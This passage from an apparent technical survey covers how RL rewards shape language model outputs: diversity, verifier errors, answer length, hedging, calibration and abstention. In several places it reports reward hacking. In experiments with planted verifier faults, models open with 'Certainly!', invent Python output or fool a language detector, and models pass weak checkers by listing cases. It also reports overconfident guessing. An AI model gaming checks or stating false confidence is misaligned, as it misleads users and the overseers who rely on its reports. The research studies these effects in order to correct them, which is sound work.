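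Even with a KL penalty, the proof assumes a policy flexible enough to represent the exact solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests bigram models, which lack that flexibility because they choose each token based only on the one before. For all eight random starting models, the proportion of valid outputs approached 1 while their variety collapsed. Other bigram policies came much closer to the target distribution, but the one that matched it best on one measure produced valid outputs only 43% of the time. Language models are far more flexible than bigram models, so the simulation does not estimate the size of the effect in practice.

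*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence of narrowing in a full language model, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3.1, on problems from the AMC-23 mathematics competition. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model beat the DPO version it started from when each had 16 attempts at a problem, but the DPO version did better when each had 256. A model with that many attempts benefits from trying different approaches, so the reversal suggests that RLVR reduced the variety of the model's solutions. The study did not measure whether the model's tone narrowed as well.

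### Similar accuracy, different styles

*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (Alam and Rastogi, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on two puzzles. Training used GRPO with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty.

In the first puzzle, the model had to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list, which is the longest series of values that rises from left to right, with skips allowed. For the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the solution is 335, 452, 606, with a length of 3. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only the correct length, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few updates and gave terse answers.

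They then changed the reward to 0.9 for the correct length plus 0.1 for format, which required a marked reasoning section and properly labeled results. Replies stayed about as long as the original model's, and nearly all contained Python code, compared with 35.1% before training. The format check did not require code, and the model did not work through the code to reach its answer. The two trained policies ended with similar accuracy despite their different styles. The run with the format reward also had a higher length limit (7,680 tokens instead of 2,048), so the format reward may not account for all of the difference.

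A bonus of 0.1 can matter so much partly because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, but four have the required format. Those four get a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0, so the standard deviation is 0.05 and the advantages are +1 and −1. A plain correctness reward would produce the same advantages if four answers were correct and four were wrong. When the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, only the format bonus distinguishes them.

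Neither policy seems to have learned to solve the puzzle. Both were poor at identifying which entries formed the subsequence, and Alam and Rastogi could largely predict the lengths the policies gave from simple features of the list, such as how often neighboring values rose.

The second puzzle asked for the largest set of activities that do not overlap in time. The standard method sorts the activities by finishing time and then picks each one that fits. Here the correctness reward improved the model's schedules as well as its count of activities. A simple program could extract a list presented as sorted from over 84% of the trained models' answers, compared with 40% of the original model's. Yet even the models that Alam and Rastogi rewarded for exact schedules sorted the whole list correctly only about 2% of the time, so their schedules did not reliably depend on the sorting step they showed.

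The Python habit may be partly specific to Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the training algorithm's limit on each update amplified the Qwen model's existing tendency to reason in code. Other researchers attribute the gains to test problems in the model's pretraining data, and the dispute is unresolved.

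### When the verifier is wrong

The exact solution preserves the mix of styles among the answers that the verifier accepts. But if the verifier's mistakes depend on style, it rewards style too. Suppose 20% of the reference model's answers give the correct value as a fraction and 10% give it as a decimal, but the verifier rejects decimals. With β at 0.5, correct fractions rise to 65% of answers and correct decimals fall to 4%.

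*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports a mistake like this on a probability problem whose reference answer is 448/15625. A rule-based verifier rejected the model's answer, 0.028672, even though the two are exactly equal. Across 500 problems, that verifier wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. A language model acting as verifier wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168.

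Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, then ran them through four mathematics verifiers. The verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one common configuration, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could cause one. These rates do not estimate how often verifiers reject correct answers in practice, because models produce some of the variants more often than others. Xin also found a verifier that allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so when the correct value was 10,000 or more, it accepted any answer off by one, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

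Rule-based verifiers do worse outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that these verifiers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers to mathematics problems, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. Verifiers based on language models more often err by accepting wrong answers, though the survey includes exceptions.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added errors to an otherwise accurate verifier to see how those errors would affect a policy. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers.

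| Planted fault | What the models learned | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers that contain a certain LaTeX marker | To avoid the marker | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Qwen answered in Chinese; OLMo fooled the language detector | Longer delay |
| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | To open with "Certainly!" before mostly sound working | Stalled at a lower level |
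| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | To write Python-like code with an invented output | Collapsed |

The models therefore learned a cheerful opening and a change of language because errors in the correctness check rewarded both. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 85.6% with an accurate verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault.

The stall follows from how GRPO calculates advantage, which is by comparing the rewards of answers in the same group. Once nearly every answer contains "Certainly", nearly every answer earns 1, and groups stop providing a signal about arithmetic. The collapse happened because the "python" fault reinforced a way of answering that produced wrong results. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. When a phrase was common at the start, accuracy tended to stall if the phrase was associated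 with correct answers and collapse if it was associated with wrong ones. Phrases that were rare and associated with wrong answers had little effect, because the models used them less as training went on.

Random errors have no such effect on style, because they are equally likely in every style. Suppose a verifier reverses 20% of its verdicts at random. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6. With the earlier settings (30% correct and β at 0.5), the exact solution is correct 59% of the time instead of 76%, but the proportions among correct answers do not change. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, random errors mostly slowed learning, although they also lowered final accuracy in runs with a KL penalty or a fixed training budget.

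A policy can also satisfy a check without doing the task. Unit tests cover only some inputs, so a wrong program may pass. Gupta and Joshi describe models that were asked to find a rule but listed individual cases instead, because the checker tested only the cases. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded the scheduling model only for sorting activities correctly, it began to submit the sorted list as its final schedule, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

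Weak tests do not always do this much damage. Gupta and Joshi cite one experiment in which incomplete programming tests inflated the training reward but left accuracy on separate problems unchanged. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find and repeat the error. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so most of the evidence comes from one model family.

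Developers can reduce wrong rejections by having a small language model recheck the answers that a rule-based verifier rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi, this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points in one study and made each training step take 6% longer. But the study did not report how often the small model accepted wrong answers, which is more dangerous than rejecting correct ones if the policy can learn to trigger it.

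## How each reward changes answer length

Training can lengthen a model's reasoning trace without lengthening its final answer, or the reverse. The models in the early RLHF experiments wrote no separate trace, so every extra token went into the final answer. Correctness rewards mostly change the trace, which contains most of the tokens a reasoning model generates. Many researchers count all generated tokens together, so their totals don't show whether the trace or the answer changed.

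### Preference rewards and longer final answers

People comparing two answers tend to pick the longer one, sometimes rightly, because it has room for more facts and steps. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how this tendency affects RLHF, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that is now several generations old. They trained on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions, and Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. In RLCD, a model wrote both answers in each pair and was told, for instance, to be unhelpful when writing the losing one.

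| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of length and score within a prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens, before → after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Part of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

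WebGPT raters preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time, which justifies a length bonus of only 0.23 points by the formula log[ q / (1 − q) ], where q is the longer answer's win rate. Yet length correlated more strongly with the reward model's score on WebGPT than on the other two datasets, probably because the model had learned little else. It matched the raters' choices only 61.5% of the time. Singhal and colleagues found that all three reward models gave the two answers in most training pairs similar scores. When the scores clearly differed, the longer answer usually scored higher, even in pairs where raters had preferred the shorter one.

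To separate length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each band. On WebGPT, answers of similar length scored almost the same before and after, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers. Length explained less of the gain on Stack, partly because answers there were already close to the length limit before PPO.

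The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, a 78-token answer scores 0.5 and a 156-token answer scores 1. Policies trained on this formula did about as well as those trained on the learned reward. The judges were language models simulating human raters, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may also favor length.

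The judges' bias doesn't fully explain the result. Sampling eight answers from the SFT model and taking the longest gave win rates of only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. The length-only reward also did worse on both datasets without the KL penalty. Singhal and colleagues suggest the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length by adding description. If so, the trained answers may have improved in quality as well as length.

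One attempted fix balanced the preference data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the policy trained with balanced data wrote shorter answers than the SFT model (148 tokens against 203) and beat the standard PPO policy in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model with 52.6% accuracy, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

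### Length bias in newer reward models

Newer reward models favor long answers less strongly, and some favor shorter ones. *PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model, to score five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The correlation between length and score was 0.31. The highest-scoring answers were on average 7.5% longer than the lowest-scoring ones, and the longest of the five scored highest in 30.8% of cases, compared with the 20% expected if length had no effect.

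The drop from 0.72 to 0.31 is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. The older figure compares answers to the same prompt, while the newer one pools answers to all prompts, even though scores for different prompts have no common zero point. The PiKa answers were also long, at about 1,300 tokens, and extra length may affect the score less at that size.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models more directly. They paired a wrong answer of about 184 words to each school mathematics question with a correct answer that was either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). A model that rewards only correctness should pick the correct answer equally often in both versions, but all five showed a significant difference. An older model based on DeBERTa picked the correct answer about half the time when it was concise and much more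 often when it was padded. Several newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was padded, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above it. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

Fein and colleagues reduced both kinds of bias without retraining the reward model. They averaged the model's internal states over padded correct answers and over concise correct answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents verbosity. They then removed that direction from the internal state before the model computed its score. This narrowed the score gap between padded and concise answers without lowering accuracy on the concise ones.

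Models still produce longer outputs after training against a recent reward model, but the increase is smaller than in 2023. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained two models on open-ended prompts with the same Skywork reward model that PiKa used. Average output rose from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens for Qwen3-4B and from 6,571 to 7,199 for GLM-4.7-Flash, about 10% in each case. Those counts include the reasoning trace, so the final answers may have grown by more or less than that. Together, these results suggest that the leading open reward models now have a smaller length bias, but none of the measurements repeats the 2023 test.

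### Length-controlled win rates

Length also distorts evaluation. AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic test, uses a language model to choose between a candidate model's answer and a baseline model's answer to the same instruction. In the original version, a developer could raise a model's win rate just by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction that estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

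The calculation, which *RainbowPO* (2024) summarizes, starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from three things: the candidate model, the instruction and the difference in length. In simplified form,

P(candidate preferred) = σ( model term + instruction term + b · length difference )

where b measures how much the judge's choice depends on length. The evaluator then sets the length difference to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all instructions. Suppose that the model and instruction terms add up to 0 and the length term is 0.4 for every instruction. The raw win rate is σ(0.4), or 60%, and the length-controlled win rate is σ(0), or 50%.

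Controlling for answer length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. It can also reverse a ranking. In one comparison in the PiKa paper, judged by GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained on the Magpie-Pro dataset had a raw win rate of 28.5%, against 27.6% for one trained on the PiKa dataset, but its answers were 28% longer. After length control, the Magpie-Pro model scored 20.2% and the PiKa model 29.0%.

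The regression treats padding and useful detail the same way. If one model's answers are longer because they include a necessary safety warning, length control may remove some of the credit for that warning. The correction also changes only the evaluation, not the reward that trained the model.

### GRPO's division by length

A plain correctness reward ignores length, yet models trained on it often write more and more, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning traces being the best-known example. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced part of this growth to the way GRPO averages over tokens. Leaving out a limit on the size of each update, GRPO maximizes

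(1/G) · Σ_i (1/|y_i|) · Σ_t ρ_i,t · A_i

where G is the number of answers in the group, |y_i| is the length of answer i in tokens (trace and final answer together), and A_i is its advantage. The ratio ρ_i,t compares the current probability of token t with its probability when the model wrote the answer. Each token therefore receives a weight of A_i / |y_i|.

In the earlier group with two correct answers out of eight, each wrong answer had an advantage of −0.58. That is −0.0029 per token if the wrong answer has 200 tokens, and −0.00058, one fifth as much, if it has 1,000.

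The standard policy gradient multiplies the advantage by the gradient of an answer's log probability, which is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, without dividing by length. The long wrong answer has five times as many tokens as the short one, so dividing by length leaves it with only a fifth of the push, relative to the short one, that the standard gradient would give it. Among correct answers, the same division favors short ones, because they get a larger push per token.

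Suppose a policy chooses among a correct reply of 200 tokens (20%), a wrong reply of 200 tokens (40%) and a wrong reply of 1,000 tokens (40%), and each reply has one adjustable number that sets its probability. If the advantage is reward minus average reward, the unbiased gradient is −0.08 for both wrong replies, so both decline together. If the long reply has a fifth of the weight, the gradients become −0.106 for the short wrong reply and −0.042 for the long one, so the long reply makes up a growing share of the mistakes.

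Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although it is not in PPO's formula. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and dividing by it does no harm.

Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), a corrected version of GRPO, divides each answer's loss by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of by the answer's own length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation. In a comparison, both algorithms were used to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with a reward for correctness alone. At first, outputs lengthened under both algorithms as the reward rose. Once the reward gains slowed, outputs kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were much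 shorter than the GRPO model's, and its accuracy was comparable.

Dr. GRPO stops dividing by both answer length and the standard deviation of the rewards, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the length change alone. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the sampled answers are wrong.

DAPO, the GRPO variant that drops groups with identical rewards, instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token has equal weight per unit of advantage. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that with GRPO's averaging, wrong answers were much longer than correct ones on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. That gap fits Liu and colleagues' explanation, but part of it could arise because harder problems lead to both longer traces and more mistakes.

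### Longer because more often correct

A rival explanation is that traces grow because longer reasoning solves more problems. In the earlier example of worked and terse answers, the exact solution raised the share of worked answers from 50% to 72%. If worked answers take 300 tokens and terse ones 20, the average length rises from 160 to about 222 tokens, even though the reward does not measure length.

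The Dr. GRPO experiment also supports this explanation. Outputs still grew along with the reward after Liu and colleagues removed the division by length, so the division can't account for all of the growth. Usefulness is a weaker explanation for why outputs kept growing under GRPO after the reward levelled off. Most plausibly, useful reasoning drives more of the early growth and the division by length drives more of the later growth.

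If training lengthens outputs because reasoning helps, it should also shorten them when reasoning doesn't help, as happened in Alam and Rastogi's subsequence puzzle. GRPO's bias toward short correct answers could have contributed, so this case doesn't show how much each cause matters.

### The effect of a token limit

Developers set a maximum number of tokens for each sampled output. A reasoning model writes its trace first, so it can reach the limit before it gives a final answer. The verifier then has no result to extract, and the reward is usually 0. In effect, the model earns a reward for answering correctly within the limit.

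Suppose a long method would reach the right answer 80% of the time if it could always finish, but half of its attempts exceed the length limit, whether or not they were on track. It then earns the reward 40% of the time, so training favors a shorter method that always finishes and is right 50% of the time. With a high enough limit, training would favor the long method.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a limit of 8,192 tokens. On problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, training barely changed the model's accuracy when it could use up to 32,768 tokens (55.3% before, 54.4% after). With outputs capped at 8,192 tokens, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 51.7%, which suggests that, on this test, the model had mainly learned to finish within the limit.

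Mu and colleagues also trained one version of the model only on correct answers and another only on wrong ones. Under the cap, the version trained on correct answers lost 1.3 points and the version trained on wrong answers lost 3.9. With a smaller model, the version trained on wrong answers also lost more. GRPO's division by length would produce this pattern, since it favors short correct answers and long wrong ones. The researchers instead attribute the difference to correct answers helping the model fit its training conditions, and they report that their findings hold despite the length bias.

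A tight limit on output length can suppress useful reasoning, while a loose one wastes computation on rambling outputs. An earlier team found that most outputs that exceeded the limit were wrong or repeated themselves endlessly. It raised the limit from 8,192 tokens to 16,384 and then 24,576, and Mu and colleagues used the same schedule in some of their runs.

### Bonuses for shorter correct answers

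A developer using a correctness reward can add a bonus for short answers that applies only to correct ones. All correct answers earn the same reward of 1, so the model can learn to prefer shorter ones without losing any correctness reward. Giving the bonus to wrong answers too would be risky, because when every sampled answer to a hard prompt is wrong, it would train the model to stop early on hard problems.

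Mu and colleagues applied such a bonus to prompts that the model finds too easy. When they sampled eight answers per problem, only 46.9% of the problems in one common training set and 27.1% in another produced a mix of right and wrong answers. The rest gave GRPO no signal because their answers were all right or all wrong. Adding a score based on relative length to the all-correct groups gave GRPO a signal from them too. The trained models used fewer tokens without losing overall performance.

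A small bonus has a large effect in these groups, for the same reason as the format bonus in Alam and Rastogi's puzzle. When the answers' rewards differ only by the bonus, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's size, so a bonus of 0.01 discourages longer correct answers as strongly as one of 0.1. A developer who wants a mild preference for shorter answers has to weaken it after this division.

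A bonus can also depend on how hard the prompt is. Weng and colleagues describe a method, DDCA, that compares length only among correct answers and scales the comparison by the group's success rate. If two of eight answers are correct, the pressure towards brevity is a quarter of what it would be if all eight were. The model can therefore keep a long trace on difficult prompts, where it may need one.

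### Length control with preference scores

Preference scores offer no such clear boundary, because they rank answers without showing which ones are good enough for brevity to matter.

The simplest way to shorten answers is to subtract a penalty for every token. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against the Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the final answers, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open trivia questions correctly. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the reward model alone did not cause these changes.

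Lamparth and colleagues explain this as a substitution. Once length is penalized, training relies more on other features that correlate with high scores, such as confident wording. Another possible cause is that a small model forced to be brief has less room for qualifications and intermediate steps. Either way, shorter answers on average don't prove that a correction worked. The researchers looked at 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it elsewhere.

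Adding length to the reward can make training favor a worse answer over a better one. Suppose four answers score 2.3, 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0, and the last one gets a bonus of 0.3 for being short. Its score rises to 2.3, and the average rises from 2.15 to 2.225. Training now makes the worst answer more likely because it scores above average, and makes the 2.2 answer less likely because it has fallen below average, although its own reward has not changed.

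The same bonus does less damage with a binary reward. If two answers earn 1 and two earn 0, giving one of the wrong answers the 0.3 bonus raises the average from 0.5 to 0.575. Both correct answers are still above the average and both wrong ones below it, because the gap between 0 and 1 is large. An answer can still end up on the wrong side of the average when nearly every answer in the group is correct and the average is close to 1.

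Weng and colleagues measured the difference by applying GR³, an existing method that rescales rewards according to length, to stored groups of answers. With the original preference scores, 11.73% of advantages changed sign. When they converted the scores to 0s and 1s and kept the same settings, only 0.30% did.

Their own method, QGLAS, keeps the two considerations separate. It first computes each answer's advantage from the preference scores alone, then adds a bonus:

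new advantage = quality advantage + λ · h

The bonus term h is above zero only for a favored answer, meaning one that already has a positive advantage, that is shorter than the average favored answer. Suppose the favored answers in a group have 400, 500 and 900 tokens, an average of 600. The 400-token answer gets the largest bonus, the 500-token answer gets a smaller one, and the 900-token answer keeps its original advantage. Every advantage keeps its sign because answers with negative advantages get no bonus and no answer's advantage is reduced. The factor λ increases when the favored answers have similar scores and decreases when their scores are far apart. A short answer can still gain more than a slightly better long one.

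Weng and colleagues compared QGLAS with GR³ and another method, GRLC, at settings that shortened outputs by about the same amount. The scores are averages over tests of instruction following, difficult conversation prompts and creative writing.

| Training | Qwen3-4B: score | Qwen3-4B: tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash: score | GLM-4.7-Flash: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 20.46 | 3,792 | 42.95 | 6,571 |
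| Preference reward only | 32.04 | 4,207 | 60.30 | 7,199 |
| GR³ | 29.20 | 2,824 | 55.14 | 4,780 |
| GRLC | 29.14 | 2,877 | 54.80 | 4,935 |
| QGLAS | 32.28 | 2,845 | 60.03 | 4,904 |

With QGLAS, both models used about a third fewer tokens than with the preference reward alone and kept nearly all of the improvement in average score. Despite the higher averages, GLM-4.7-Flash's instruction-following score fell from 53.0 to 40.1 with the preference reward alone and to 39.0 with QGLAS. The token counts again combine the trace and the final answer, so the shortened model might reply sooner even if its final answers are no shorter.

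## Hedging, confidence and declining to answer

A model asked for the capital of Kazakhstan can hedge ("I think it's Astana"), state a number ("Astana, confidence 70%") or abstain ("I don't know"). The probabilities it assigned to the tokens it wrote are a fourth sign of uncertainty, though users seldom see them. These signs can be inconsistent. A model may write "It's Astana" without hedging after giving that city a probability of only 0.4, or state 95% confidence in answers that are right half the time.

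| | Plain correctness reward | Preference reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wording | No effect if the extracted result is the same | Can raise or lower the score |
| Stated confidence | No effect | Can raise or lower the score |
| Token probabilities | Not part of the answer, but training changes them | Not part of the answer, but training changes them |
| Abstention | Earns 0, like a wrong answer | Can raise or lower the score |

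### Hedges and preference scores

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities. Each response was only an opening, such as "I think it's", with no city named. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's") 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings means the plain one would be preferred more than 99% of the time.

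The preference data behind that reward model showed a much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, which would justify a gap of less than half a point. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. As with jargon, the reward model seems to have exaggerated a mild preference. However, openings without an answer are unlike anything in its training data, which may explain their extreme scores.

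Raters may have rejected hedged answers because more of them were wrong, even if they didn't mind the hedging. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models from 2023 to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones. If the answers in the preference data followed the same pattern, raters who preferred correct answers would have rejected hedged answers more often than emphatic ones.

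Whatever the cause, losing hedges matters because people take a plain statement as a confident one. In a trivia game, 25 participants saw the start of an AI's reply and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time after a plain or emphatic opening, and looked the answer up about 90% of the time after a hedge. In a longer version with feedback, the AI made five emphatic mistakes in the first 20 rounds, then expressed its confidence accurately for 30 more. Participants averaged 86% in those last 30 rounds, compared with 98% for a group whose AI had instead hedged five correct answers.

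### Reward models and stated confidence

Adding a confidence score to an answer allows a cleaner test, because the rest of the text can stay the same. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of chosen and rejected answers from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. They compared copies of each answer that differed only in whether they ended with a random high score (7 to 10) or a random low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even for answers that the benchmark marks as the worse of the pair. So did a DPO model used as a scorer.

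Policies showed the same tendency. On a set of common-sense questions, two models trained only with SFT stated a wide range of confidence levels. Their successors, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, stated high confidence almost every time.

Researchers usually measure such mismatches with expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90% on 60 answers, of which 70% are correct, and 50% on another 40, of which 50% are correct. Its expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

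Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. PPO-M gives the reward model extra training pairs, in which a chosen answer should score higher with high confidence and a rejected answer should score higher with low confidence. On a set of school mathematics problems, it lowered the calibration error of a Llama 3 8B policy by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

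reward = r + 2 · (r − average r) · (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, the average is the mean of r over recent answers, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is 2, an answer that scores 3 earns 3.8 with a confidence of 0.9 and 2.2 with a confidence of 0.1. An answer that scores 1 earns 0.2 with a confidence of 0.9 and 1.8 with a confidence of 0.1.

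Both repairs tie confidence to the reward model's score for an answer, which may be wrong. PPO-C's reward is also linear in s, so a policy that fully optimized it would always state 1 or 0, depending on whether it expected an above-average score, and never a value in between such as 70%. In practice, PPO-C still lowered calibration error compared with ordinary PPO.

The reward models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty experiment is indirect evidence that the bias may have weakened, since their newer reward model did not raise the policy's confidence on its own. But that policy had already been through preference training, so it may have had little room to become more confident.

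### Why guessing pays under a correctness reward

If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, a plain correctness reward gives it p on average for attempting an answer and 0 for abstaining, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is better than abstaining. Hedging the answer doesn't change the reward, as in the 37 × 29 example.

GRPO applies the same arithmetic within a group of answers. Suppose eight answers to a question include one correct answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions. The correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so training discourages "I don't know" as much as a wrong answer. Groups with no correct answer give no training signal, so no group ever makes abstention more likely. A model that learns to guess on questions it sometimes gets right may also guess on questions it never gets right.

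*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the general argument that models invent answers partly because training and benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong, which favors a confident guess over an honest "I don't know". It proposes penalizing errors, giving abstention zero or partial credit, and telling the model what the penalty is.

If an error costs λ, an attempt earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. That is above zero, the value of abstaining, only when

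p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with λ = 3, when it is more than 75% likely. A model with a 60% chance of being right would gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average by answering when λ = 1, but lose 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 when λ = 3. A developer can also choose a threshold t first and set the penalty to t / (1 − t), which gives a penalty of 9 for a threshold of 90%.

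### Calibration after training on correctness

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* measures how a plain correctness reward affects calibration. The experimenters trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, for about 120 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on five benchmarks. They measured confidence both from token probabilities and by asking the model to state it as a number.

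| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no confidence requested | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| Calibration error, token probabilities | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| Overconfidence error, token probabilities | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| Calibration error, stated confidence | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Overconfidence error, stated confidence | 0.426 | 0.363 |

The paper's claim that RLVR harms calibration rests on a rise in positive calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362. This measure counts only the bands in which confidence exceeds accuracy. Ordinary calibration error fell, and with stated confidence both measures fell. By the paper's formulas, positive calibration error is a part of ordinary calibration error and can't be larger, yet the paper reports 0.362 for the first and 0.248 for the second. The experimenters must have computed at least one of them differently, perhaps by averaging over the overconfident bands alone.

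A better sign of harm is that the model's confidence became less informative after training. ROC-AUC, which here measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for token probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence. Chance is 0.5, so the trained model's stated confidence was almost no help in telling whether an answer was right.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a reading-comprehension dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They first removed one or both of those paragraphs from many examples. Training on correctness raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and lowered calibration error, the gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy, from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other tests, accuracy barely changed (53.3% to 53.9%) and calibration error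 rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

Those figures match a model that always states 100% confidence. Such a model has a calibration error of 0.37 if it is right 63% of the time and 0.46 if it is right 53.9% of the time. In both cases, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The error was therefore lower on HotpotQA because the model's answers improved, not because its confidence estimates did. Where the answers didn't improve, the extra confidence made calibration worse.

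A plain correctness reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so the rise in confidence has to be a side effect. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* explains the rise in token probabilities with a proof that, without a KL penalty, a policy that gives only one answer can be optimal. A network that becomes that certain about its training questions will be about as certain about similar ones, even though a small change in a question can make the answer wrong.

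### Making abstention neutral

The simplest fix is to give abstention its own reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO with rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the penalty rule with λ = 1. In the group with one correct answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, the advantages become +1.98 for the correct answer, −0.90 for each wrong answer and +0.54 for each abstention. Abstention gets a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, which is equivalent to the 50% threshold.

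The researchers trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them with and without retrieved documents. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on CRAG with documents.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| SFT on reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" as the target on unknown questions | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
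| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
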